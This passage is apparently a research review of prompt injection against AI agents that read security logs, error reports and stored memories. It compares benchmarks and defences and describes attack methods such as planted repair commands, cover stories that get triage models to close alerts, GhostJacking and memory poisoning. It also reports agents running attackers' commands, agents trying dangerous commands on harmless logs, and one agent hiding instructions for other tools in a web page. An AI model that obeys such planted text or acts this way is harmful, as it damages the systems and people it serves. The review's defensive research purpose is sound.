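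Wrapping each field in tags and telling the model that the contents were untrusted cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Adding a keyword filter to the tags brought it down to 13.2%, and combining the tags with restricted answers brought it to 11.8%. These averages make the defences look more effective than they were because they include two classes of attack that hardly worked even without defences. For persona hijacks and context manipulation alone, either of the two stronger defences cut the average from about 51% to about 23%.

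In one case, restricting the model's answers made the defence weaker. Persona hijacks changed 15% of labels when the model had only the tags, and 33% when its answers were restricted as well. The researchers explain that restricting the output leaves the false claim in the input, but so do the tags, so this doesn't account for the increase. They also give no false-alarm rates for the 80 harmless entries in each test, so it is unknown whether the defences make the model flag more of them.

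### Why the measured rates differ

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much weaker resistance. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain planted text. They tested three production models against attacks with four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. Attacks that split the text across several entries, which weakens filters that read one entry at a time, still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

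The researchers then combined an input filter, firmer instructions in the prompt and a check on the output. Together, these layers reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, to a success rate of 8.4%. This implies a starting rate of about 87%, so the reduction seems to be measured from near the highest rate rather than the average.

The average attack success rates without defences, 83.4% in LogInject and 26.6% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measure different things. The studies used different models, and LogInject's goals include taking over the output, which may be easier than getting a clear attack labelled harmless. The lower average also combines strong and weak attacks. In that study, GPT-4o mini appears immune to overrides when labelling but almost defenceless against imitated structure when summarising, and changing only the scoring rule can move a result from 0% to 96%.

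An attack's success can also depend on how the analyst words the request. Nakajima tested agents that examine a compromised Windows computer using Velociraptor, a tool for collecting forensic evidence. He hid an instruction in the settings of a scheduled task, with brackets that imitated the end of the tool's reply. He ran the same attack on four models with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each. With the open model Qwen3-235B, the attack never succeeded under the most formal request but succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs under the other three. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rates for the four requests were 0%, 10%, 34% and 0%.

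The most formal request required an answer in a fixed JSON format, and Nakajima attributes the low rates to that format. That may be right, but the request also set out the steps of the investigation and listed the warning signs to look for, and either could have helped. The planted text also included an instruction to reply with a particular sentence, which doesn't fit the format. An attacker who knew the format could ask for a false value inside it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, restricting the answers did not bring persona hijacks close to zero.

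Laboratory tests can also skip the steps between the attacker's request and the model. A real SIEM may shorten or reformat a field on the way in, which could ruin a planted sentence, as web-address encoding did on HotelReservation. In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each field reached and steered the agents that read from the SIEM. The published abstract gives no figures.

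### Cover stories instead of commands

Newer models resist fixed instruction-like phrases well. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 on triage in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. He told both models to treat every field as untrusted data. The phrases led Flash-Lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 to close no extra cases.

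He then used another model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for fields that an intruder legitimately controls, such as the name of the intruder's own program or the stated reason for needing access. After each attempt, it learned only the triage model's verdict before trying again. Without any planted text, Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases. The attacker got it to close 22% of the rest on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Three more attempts did not raise that percentage.

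The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that a site-reliability team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent repair, or a ticket number given as the reason for an action. Like the false degree on the CV, these are false facts, not commands. The 56% is probably higher than most real intruders could achieve, because they seldom find out whether an alert was closed, but the first-attempt rates did not depend on that feedback.

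Cover stories also get past filters that look for injections. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that recognises known injection patterns as logs enter the SIEM. It moves the matching text into a separate field and preserves the rest of the alert, so analysts keep the other evidence. But the example patterns include explicit overrides, which already fail against current models, and none of the patterns matches a sentence about an approved repair. A language model then checks the alert for attempts to give it orders, which a cover story doesn't contain. A last check requires the recommended action to come from an approved list, but that list includes taking no action, which is what a hidden intruder wants.

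Limiting the agent's privileges leaves a similar gap. Nakajima found that a restricted investigator role in Velociraptor blocks attacks that make the agent run commands. The role doesn't stop the agent from overlooking malicious evidence or blaming a legitimate program, because the agent can do either just by giving a wrong answer.

Canale had more success limiting which alerts the model could close. Conventional software first gives each alert a risk score, and the riskiest alerts go straight to an analyst. The model may close the others only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts received 102 of the 127 regardless of the model's decision, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without hiding any of the 25, although it hid four attacks in three later runs.

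In the first three runs, Gemini 4 still mistakenly closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity. The attacks stayed visible because each had raised at least one other alert. An attacker who needs only one success benefits from many attempts, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs the model to close every alert. If the model closes each of $k$ alerts independently with probability $p$, the chance of hiding them all is $p^k$. At $p = 0.5$ and $k = 4$, that is about 6%. Real alerts are not independent, since one good cover story might explain all four.

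The adaptive attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted in the complete system, but with so few cases, its true success rate could be as high as 35%. The risk score also helps only with attacks that the detection software recognises. The system detected 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

### Provider-derived and client-supplied fields

Another defence sorts the fields of each record by who determines their value. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* sets it out for an agent that investigates visits to a decoy, in this case an Amazon storage container, or *bucket*, that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records every request to the decoy. The paper reduces each record to nine fields:

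$$e = \langle t, \iota, \kappa, \rho, \beta, a, o, \epsilon, u \rangle$$

It then divides them into a provider-derived set $T = \{t, \iota, \kappa, \rho, \beta, a, \epsilon\}$, which Amazon works out from the authenticated request, and a client-supplied set $A = \{o, u\}$, which Amazon copies from what the client sent. The invented record below shows an intruder with a stolen key downloading a file.

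| Field | Value in the sample record | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Time ($t$) | 02:14:07 | Provider-derived |
| Source address ($\iota$) | 203.0.113.50 | Provider-derived |
| Access key ($\kappa$) | A temporary key | Provider-derived |
| Acting identity ($\rho$) | The role "report-builder" | Provider-derived |
| Bucket ($\beta$) | The decoy finance archive | Provider-derived |
| Action ($a$) | Download an object | Provider-derived |
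| Error code ($\epsilon$) | None | Provider-derived |
| Object name ($o$) | api_keys.txt | Client-supplied |
| Client software ($u$) | A sentence claiming that this is an approved backup test | Client-supplied |

Only provider-derived fields decide which records belong together. The software groups them by address, key, identity and bucket:

$$\pi(e) = \langle \iota, \kappa, \rho, \beta \rangle$$

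Records with the same $\pi(e)$ form one session if each comes within 15 minutes of the one before, and the agent investigates each session as a single incident. If the software also grouped records by the client's name, the intruder could change that name with every request and split the theft of fifty files into fifty minor incidents. Under the paper's rule, the sentence about a backup test does not affect the grouping.

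Client-supplied text can still affect the agent's conclusions if the model reads it. The paper therefore proposes shortening and escaping this text, then giving it to the model in a marked region with an instruction to treat it as data. The prototype does not do this, and nobody has tested it against planted text. The marked region resembles the tags in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Persona hijacks and context manipulation still succeeded against those tags in 11% to 75% of cases, depending on the task.

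An operator could go further and withhold all client-supplied fields from the model. In the sample record, this would remove the false backup story but also the name of the stolen file, so the agent could report that somebody downloaded an object from the finance archive, but not that it was called api_keys.txt. If this happened on a production bucket, the company might not realise that it had to replace its keys. An analyst could look up the name in the original record, but only if the agent had escalated the incident.

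Grouping records only by provider-derived fields also misses some links between them. If the same rare program appears at three addresses, one intruder may be behind all three, but the rule treats them as separate sessions. To compare client-supplied values, the paper suggests a *salted hash*, a scrambled fingerprint that shows whether two values match without revealing the text. This keeps planted sentences out of the comparison. But the intruder still chooses the values, and can prevent a match by changing one character or create a false one by copying another program's name.

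Intruders can influence provider-derived fields too. They can switch to another address or wait before continuing. In one of the paper's ten tests, a twenty-minute pause was enough to make the system report one attack as two unrelated incidents. Amazon doesn't supply all of the recorded identity either, because whoever takes on a temporary role chooses a short session name that becomes part of it. Every provider-derived field in the sample record is accurate, yet the acting identity is "report-builder", because CloudTrail records whose key made the request and cannot detect that the key was stolen.

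## Debugging agents that run commands found in logs and alerts

When planted text misleads a security assistant, an analyst can still correct the wrong verdict. A debugging agent, however, can do damage directly. It is a language model that looks for the cause of a software fault and runs commands to repair it, and a log entry may contain an attacker's command that looks like the repair. The AIOpsDoom trials counted an attack as successful once the agent recommended the harmful fix. In April 2026, Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, tested whether agents would also run an attacker's command, using *LogJack*, a benchmark that measures how often they run it word for word.

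### The LogJack benchmark

LogJack consists of 42 texts, or *payloads*: 32 attacks and ten harmless controls. Shah placed each among realistic log entries on Amazon's cloud service. The logs are of five kinds: application logs, error reports, the output of automated software builds, CloudTrail records of account activity, and logs from short programs that run on demand. As with AIOpsDoom, the attacker needs no special access.

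Most of the attacks aim to widen an account's permissions, copy data out, change settings or create new resources. Six aim for *remote code execution*, which means running a program of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. Some payloads are openly worded as system overrides. Others split a command across several lines or bury it in structured data. The disguised ones imitate ordinary maintenance notes. In one, a believable permission error comes with a "resolution" that cites a numbered company procedure and gives a command granting the service far more permissions than it needs.

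The agent had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. Shah's software intercepted every command without executing it, and ended the run at the first one that matched a list of dangerous patterns. He tested eight models from seven providers, with three versions of the agent's instructions:

- The *active* prompt says that the agent can run commands to investigate and fix problems.
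- The *passive* prompt adds that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes.
- The *encouraged* prompt tells it to execute a fix directly once it has identified one.

Each model received each attack five times under each prompt, giving 160 trials for each combination of model and prompt. The table shows how often the first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one, and how often the agent tried any dangerous command.

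| Model | Planted command, active prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, active prompt | Planted command, passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
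| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o resisted one obvious payload in all five trials but ran a disguised one, which included a made-up procedure number, in all five. Devstral also ran a planted command in all five trials, and its stated reason was that the logs documented the resolution. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a payload as suspicious and removed the address the data would have been sent to, but then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

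Recognising an attack did not reliably stop a model from doing something dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of its 160 trials but tried dangerous commands of its own in 31. It tried none on the harmless logs, so the attack logs apparently changed its behaviour. The comparison is rough because there were only ten harmless logs, which cannot be copies of the 32 attack logs with the planted text removed. A log about missing permissions might lead an agent to change permissions even if nobody had planted anything in it. Opus 4.6 was no more likely to run dangerous commands on the attack logs than on the harmless ones. Some of the harmless logs describe repairs that engineers had already completed, and an agent that runs those commands again is a risk even without an attacker.

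### What the prompts and filters changed

The passive prompt was the most effective measure in the benchmark. With it, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in 2% of trials or less, and no model ran a dangerous command on a harmless log. Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, so an operator who relies on this prompt needs to know how well the model obeys it. The prompt also rules out the repairs that many operators want the agent to make.

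Encouragement had much less effect than prohibition. Shah reports results under all three prompts for the six payloads that aim at remote code execution. Both Claude models resisted every time. The other six models ran the planted command in 108 of 180 trials with the active prompt, 114 with the encouraged prompt and 8 with the passive one. Oddly, Llama ran it less often with the encouraged prompt (19 of 30 trials) than with the active one (29 of 30).

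Shah also passed the logs through commercial filters designed to detect injections. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged only the most obvious of the 32 attacks, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool output, so it never examined the logs. An open-source classifier found one attack and raised one false alarm. But all the filters detected the same payloads when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. He attributes the difference to the timestamps, service names and error traces, which make the planted text look like normal operations.

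If that is right, an operator might do better by extracting the message from each log entry and filtering it separately. Shah didn't test this, and it could raise many false alarms because genuine error messages often contain repair advice. Checks on the agent's proposed commands caught some attacks that the input filters missed, because dangerous commands have recognisable forms. When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme didn't cover bypasses of safety filters.

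### How much a zero proves

Sonnet's 0% is good evidence that it does not habitually copy repair commands out of logs. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.3%, but this treats all 160 trials as independent. In the cases he describes in detail, all five runs of a payload had the same outcome. If that were typical, there would be only 32 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 11%.

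LogJack's scoring can also miss harm. The benchmark ended a run at the first dangerous command, so the results don't show what Sonnet would have done next in the 31 trials where it tried a dangerous command of its own. An attacker also may not care whether the agent copies the planted command exactly. A log entry that falsely reports a missing permission could lead the agent to write the command that grants it, and LogJack would not count this as running the planted command.

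Shah gave all the models the same fixed payloads, so Sonnet faced no adaptive attack. A zero success rate in one setting also doesn't predict the rate in another, as results for Opus 4.6 show. According to VentureBeat, which examined the system card (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model), injections failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In LogJack, the same model ran the planted command in 14 of 160 trials.

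### Newer models

The models tested in LogJack are no longer the newest, and resistance has improved quickly. In May 2026, attempts to hijack a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, VentureBeat reported. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5.

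Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the report. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15, according to Anthropic figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, the chance was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company in that comparison, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

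OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan. But it gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, where Anthropic gives 20.0%, so the two companies evidently ran the test differently. If Astra's rate fell in the same proportion as Sol's, it would be about 6% on Anthropic's version, still well above Opus 5's 2.0%. This rough guess suggests that the gap between Astra and Opus 5 is real.

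Astra did better on OpenAI's own test, resisting 99.79% of indirect injections compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so they may resemble attacks Astra was trained on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the percentages measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one success.

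Gray Swan's attacks cover coding, other tool use and computer use. The 1,810 attacks in OpenAI's evaluation come from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. None of the published figures for Opus 5.5 or Astra appears to come from LogJack. Rerunning LogJack on these models would show whether disguised maintenance notes still work.

Operators also don't always choose the strongest model, especially for reading large volumes of logs. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is meant for quick, repetitive jobs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use environments. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mainly when operating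 graphical interfaces.

Developers have begun to add checks that do not depend on the model resisting malicious text. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic introduced a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Shah suggests a similar check using fixed rules that approve reading automatically, ask a person before any change, and block shell commands and changes to permissions. He expects these rules to prevent most of his attacks but did not test them.

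### An assistant that reads its own logs

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can connect to a user's email, cloud accounts and computer. When something goes wrong, it can read its own logs to find the problem. Kerkhofs and his colleagues at the security company Eye Security found that strangers could write to those logs (*Log poisoning in AI agents*, 2026).

A program that connects to OpenClaw sends *headers*, short fields that describe the request, such as the browser name and the site it comes from. OpenClaw copied these two headers into its log unchanged. The researchers inserted nearly 15 kilobytes through them, roughly 2,500 words of English. An attacker could do the same to any OpenClaw installation reachable from the internet, then wait for its owner to ask for help with a fault.

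In the researchers' test, the planted text reached the model, but OpenClaw identified it as an injection, warned the user and refused to act on it. Kerkhofs says the team could not execute commands directly and classes the flaw as an indirect prompt injection risk. He reports no attacks by anyone else. His evidence shows that outsiders could write to the log, but not that they could control the assistant.

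The developers fixed the flaw before Kerkhofs published his account in February 2026. Version 2026.2.13 cleans and shortens the headers, according to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*. Shortening them rules out a 2,500-word message, but LogJack's disguised payloads need only a few lines. The fix's effect on payloads that short depends on how many characters it leaves and which ones it removes.

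### Security alerts as commands

In August 2026, the security company Tenet presented a more successful attack, GhostJacking, at the DEF CON 34 conference. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* names its presenters as Barak Sternberg, Nevo Poran and Ron Bobrov. The attacker plants text in an error log, and an agent connected to the logging service reads that text when a user asks for help with the errors.

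PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* summarises demonstrations on three services. The first used Cloudflare, whose firewall blocks suspicious requests to a website. The attacker puts an instruction in a request that the firewall is bound to reject. The firewall correctly blocks the request and records it. An agent reviewing the event then follows the instruction and changes the site's DNS records, which tell browsers which server to contact, to point to a destination the attacker controls.

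The second demonstration used Datadog, a monitoring service. A crafted alert led a coding agent to run commands and reveal credentials. The third used Sentry, a service that collects software errors. False content in Sentry influenced a repair proposed by one AI tool, and a coding agent then trusted the proposal. The attacker's text had become another tool's recommendation, with nothing to show that it came from an outsider's error report. Recording provenance at each step would at least allow a later check to detect the text's origin.

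PointGuard AI describes all three as controlled laboratory tests and says nobody has confirmed an attack on a production system. It mentions a high success rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the Cloudflare setup, but cautions against applying that rate to other models or configurations.

Tenet had published an earlier version of the attack in June under the name "Agentjacking". Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a single fake error report, sent through Sentry's public interfaces, can make a coding agent run an attacker's code on a developer's machine. Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those that could receive such a report, and more than 100 agents that acted on injected text. The agents are stronger evidence, but they were responding to researchers, so the count does not show that criminals have used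 the method. Tenet also sells protection against rogue agents, so independent researchers should repeat the test.

According to Zerberos Blog, the success rate was about 85% across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and the agents ran the planted commands even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. In LogJack, one sentence in the prompt stopped most models, but that passive prompt forbids all repairs, so the agent does not have to work out who wrote the log. An agent that must repair a fault while ignoring untrusted data has to decide which parts of the error report to believe, and the report is often its main source of information about the fault.

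### Injections found in the wild

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint looked for existing attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten payloads they found in web content. Some were fairly harmless. One contained a claim that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and another contained instructions to credit a particular man and recommend his consulting services.

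Others could have caused serious damage. One tried to make a coding agent delete files and directories, and another tried to obtain secret access keys. A third contained a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and complete instructions for sending it. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint concluded from these details that the author meant the payload for immediate use and wasn't just probing. That is a reasonable reading of the author's intention, but it isn't evidence that any agent paid, and the article reports no successful attack by any of the ten.

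Many of the payloads probably fail against better models. The common openings that Forcepoint lists either tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions or address any language model that reads the page. Stock phrases like these failed against the operations agents in the AIOpsDoom experiments. But keeping a web page online costs almost nothing, and the attack can succeed with a single visit from a poorly protected agent that can make payments or run commands. LogJack's results for Llama suggest that such agents could exist.

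There are other signs that attackers are interested. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* summarises a case in which an AI agent under test hid instructions for other coding tools in the text of a web page, until a human software maintainer caught it. *LogJack* cites an incident in which an attacker slipped a prompt into a code editor extension, telling Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer, to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. That attacker tampered with the software itself rather than writing in a log as an outsider.

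It is hard to measure how often these payloads succeed, because a web search finds the planted text but not the agents that read it. Victims may not recognise an attack either. Zerberos Blog notes that the system permits every step of Agentjacking: reading the error report, running a command for the developer and using the developer's credentials. A company would notice if its agent deleted a database, but it could easily blame the agent's own judgement, because agents can also try dangerous commands when there is no attack. In LogJack, Llama did so in 44% of runs on harmless logs.

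## False facts planted in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. An attacker who gets a false fact into those notes can mislead the agent weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. A misleading log entry, by contrast, works only while the agent is reading the log.

### How a note outlives its source

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the software around it stores notes and adds the relevant ones to later inputs. Some agents store full records of past tasks, each with the user's question, the model's reasoning and the answer. When a new question arrives, the software finds the records with the most similar questions and gives them to the model as worked examples. Other agents store short facts, such as the user's usual airline.

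*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's post for the security company Forcepoint, gives an invented example. A travel assistant reads a web page about flight disruption, where text hidden from human readers names a fake company as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later the airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends the fake company. The saved note lacks the clues that might have raised suspicion, because the program that extracted the page's text dropped the formatting that hid the sentence, and the assistant didn't record the page in the note.

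Notes lose other marks of their origin when an agent merges them. In *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues found that merging often keeps a claim but drops the limits on what its source was entitled to decide. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

To succeed, a planted note has to get through three stages:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{recalled})$$

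*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs one crafted email to store a note in an agent's memory. The note has no effect until the user raises a sensitive topic. *Hidden in Memory* studies false memories about the user, planted through a document, web page or code repository. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that those storing text whole were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the planted text somewhat, and breaking it into separate facts weakened it more. Notes from tools or other agents corrupted the agents more often than notes from users.

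### Planting records with ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory without access to the database. The attack assumes that all of the agent's users share one memory.

Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B. He asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B, and stores the question and its reasoning in memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the added claim each time. The agent keeps looking up B because it uses its earlier records as examples. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question about A, answered with B's data. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves this record because the two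 questions are similar.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the planting attempts succeeded, and the agents followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of the victims' later questions. Planting succeeded more than 95% of the time in all six combinations of agent, data and model, but attack success exceeded 70% in only three, although people often quote "over 70%" as the general result. Attack success ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for one of the shopping agents. Most of the agents handled unrelated questions about as well as before, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

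The shopping agent stored a record only if the user was satisfied with the result. This rule uses satisfaction as a sign that the answer is correct, but during the attack the user is the attacker.

### What genuine records change

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, argued that MINJA's conditions were too favourable to the attacker, because a hospital's agent would already hold many genuine records. They repeated the patient swap on two small models, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The attacker planted two records in the tests shown in the first two rows of the table and four in the rest.

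| Memory before the attack | Records recalled per question | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also report how often the planted text reached the model, which separates recall from action. With three records recalled, the presence of six genuine records in memory cut that share from 100% to 26.67%. The genuine records also made the model less likely to act on the planted text when it did reach the model. The model acted on it 62% of the time when memory was otherwise empty, but only 25% to 40% of the time with genuine records beside it.

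The study is small, with only one pair of patients, and some of its percentages can't come from the full set of 50 planted texts (6.67% would be one success in 15, or two in 30). Its attacker was also weaker than the one in MINJA, who sent 15 questions for each pair of patients. In Sunil and colleagues' printed example, the shortened question still contains the false claim. Their agent ranked records by the number of single-character edits separating two questions, so this extra text pushed the planted records down the ranking.

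Dong and colleagues had already found that genuine records help in some settings. When they raised the number of genuine questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but stayed above 80% for swapped medicines and for shopping. None of the genuine questions concerned the attacker's target. Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital to make the attack very hard, but a planted record competes only with records similar to the question, and a newly admitted patient has few of those.

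TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* mixes up the two studies. It attributes MINJA's results to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models in the later study.

Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. It wouldn't stop false notes that arrive in a document the victim asks the agent to read.

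### A false history and an altered plan

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, a platform for cryptocurrency agents whose memory is shared across users and applications. They first tried a plain prompt injection, a reply on the social network X asking the agent to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. Marking text from X as untrusted data stopped this attack.

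The researchers then sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service, with an invented exchange in the format of the agent's stored history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a user later asked it on X to transfer money, the agent retrieved the invented history and sent the money to the attacker's address on a test network.

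To measure the effect more broadly, the team built CrAIBench, a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks, and gave four models the same false instructions as either web content or memory. The instructions almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as web content, but as memory they succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the test. The benchmark places the false history directly in the model's input, so the 55.1% covers only the last of the three stages, in which the agent acts on a note it has already stored and recalled. All four models are also now old.

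In their separate work on web agents, Patlan and colleagues altered an agent's plan for its current task. Without defences, ordinary prompt injection and altered plans each stole private data more than 80% of the time. Data markers and safety guidelines stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single alteration to stored context still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E, which has a separate planner, and 63% on Browser-use, which doesn't.

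The comparison is uneven because the attacker needed write access to the plan, which the author of a web page normally lacks. It shows how much harm an attacker can do by altering context that the agent trusts, but not how easily an attacker could gain that access.

The planted steps worked best when they seemed to follow from the user's task. In a separate test of data theft on Agent-E, unrelated steps never succeeded, related steps succeeded 35.6% of the time, and steps that led gradually from the task to the theft succeeded 53.3%. Whether the planted content was opinion or fact mattered even more. Planted opinions on the same theme as the task succeeded in 94.7% of runs, but planted factual errors succeeded in only 18.7%, presumably because the agent could check the facts against what it found or already knew.

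### Scoring each note for risk

Faizan proposes that software score every new note before the agent stores it. The software can't observe whether a note is true, so it uses five signals as proxies. Depending on the score, it could reject the note, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

| Signal | Points | What it stands in for | What an attacker can set |
|---|---|---|---|
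| Reputation of the source | Not stated | The honesty of the writer | Where to place the text, including shared documents |
| Wording meant to shape future behaviour | 30 | An intention to steer the agent | All of it |
| A contact new to the organisation | 30 | A stranger posing as a partner | Some of it, since earlier contact makes a name familiar |
| Conflict with an older note | 40 | The new claim being false | Little, if a correct older note exists |
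| A sensitive subject, such as payments | 20 | The harm a false note could do | Little, since the subject follows from the attacker's aim |

Suppose a company's agent has stored a paper supplier's accounts address, and an attacker wants to replace it with his own. The table below scores four versions of the note and leaves out the source, for which Faizan gives no points.

| Note | Wording | New contact | Conflict | Sensitive subject | Total |
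|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False address, with a request to remember it | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| False address, stated plainly | 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| False address, stated plainly, with no older address on file | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Real new address, announced by the supplier | 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 90 |

The false address and the real one both score 90 when stated plainly, so no threshold can reject one and accept the other. Checking the source might tell them apart, but a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can send false news from it. Forged approvals in messages raise the same problem. Faizan's rule would hold both notes until the user confirms them. This works if the user phones the supplier on a number from an old invoice. If the user clicks "confirm" without checking, the agent saves the false address. If nobody answers the request, the agent keeps writing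 to an address the supplier may have abandoned.

The conflict signal also favours whichever note came first. If the attacker's address is already on file, the supplier's real address triggers the warning.

Faizan's demonstration program uses simpler rules and shows how easily such a score becomes too cautious. It adds 25 points for each suspicious pattern and 25 more if the user hasn't confirmed the note, and it doesn't use any note that scores 50 or more. Words such as "vendor", "support" and "contact" count as a pattern, so the program wouldn't use an unconfirmed note that a vendor closes on Fridays.

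### Which defences anyone has tested

Faizan's five-signal score is only a proposal, since the demonstration covers one invented web page and doesn't use the published points. Sunil and colleagues tested a related defence on their health-record agent. The defence gave each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks such as whether the generated code was safe and suited the question, and whether the text contained known poisoning phrases. Some checks compared the agent's answer with the correct one, which a working hospital wouldn't have.

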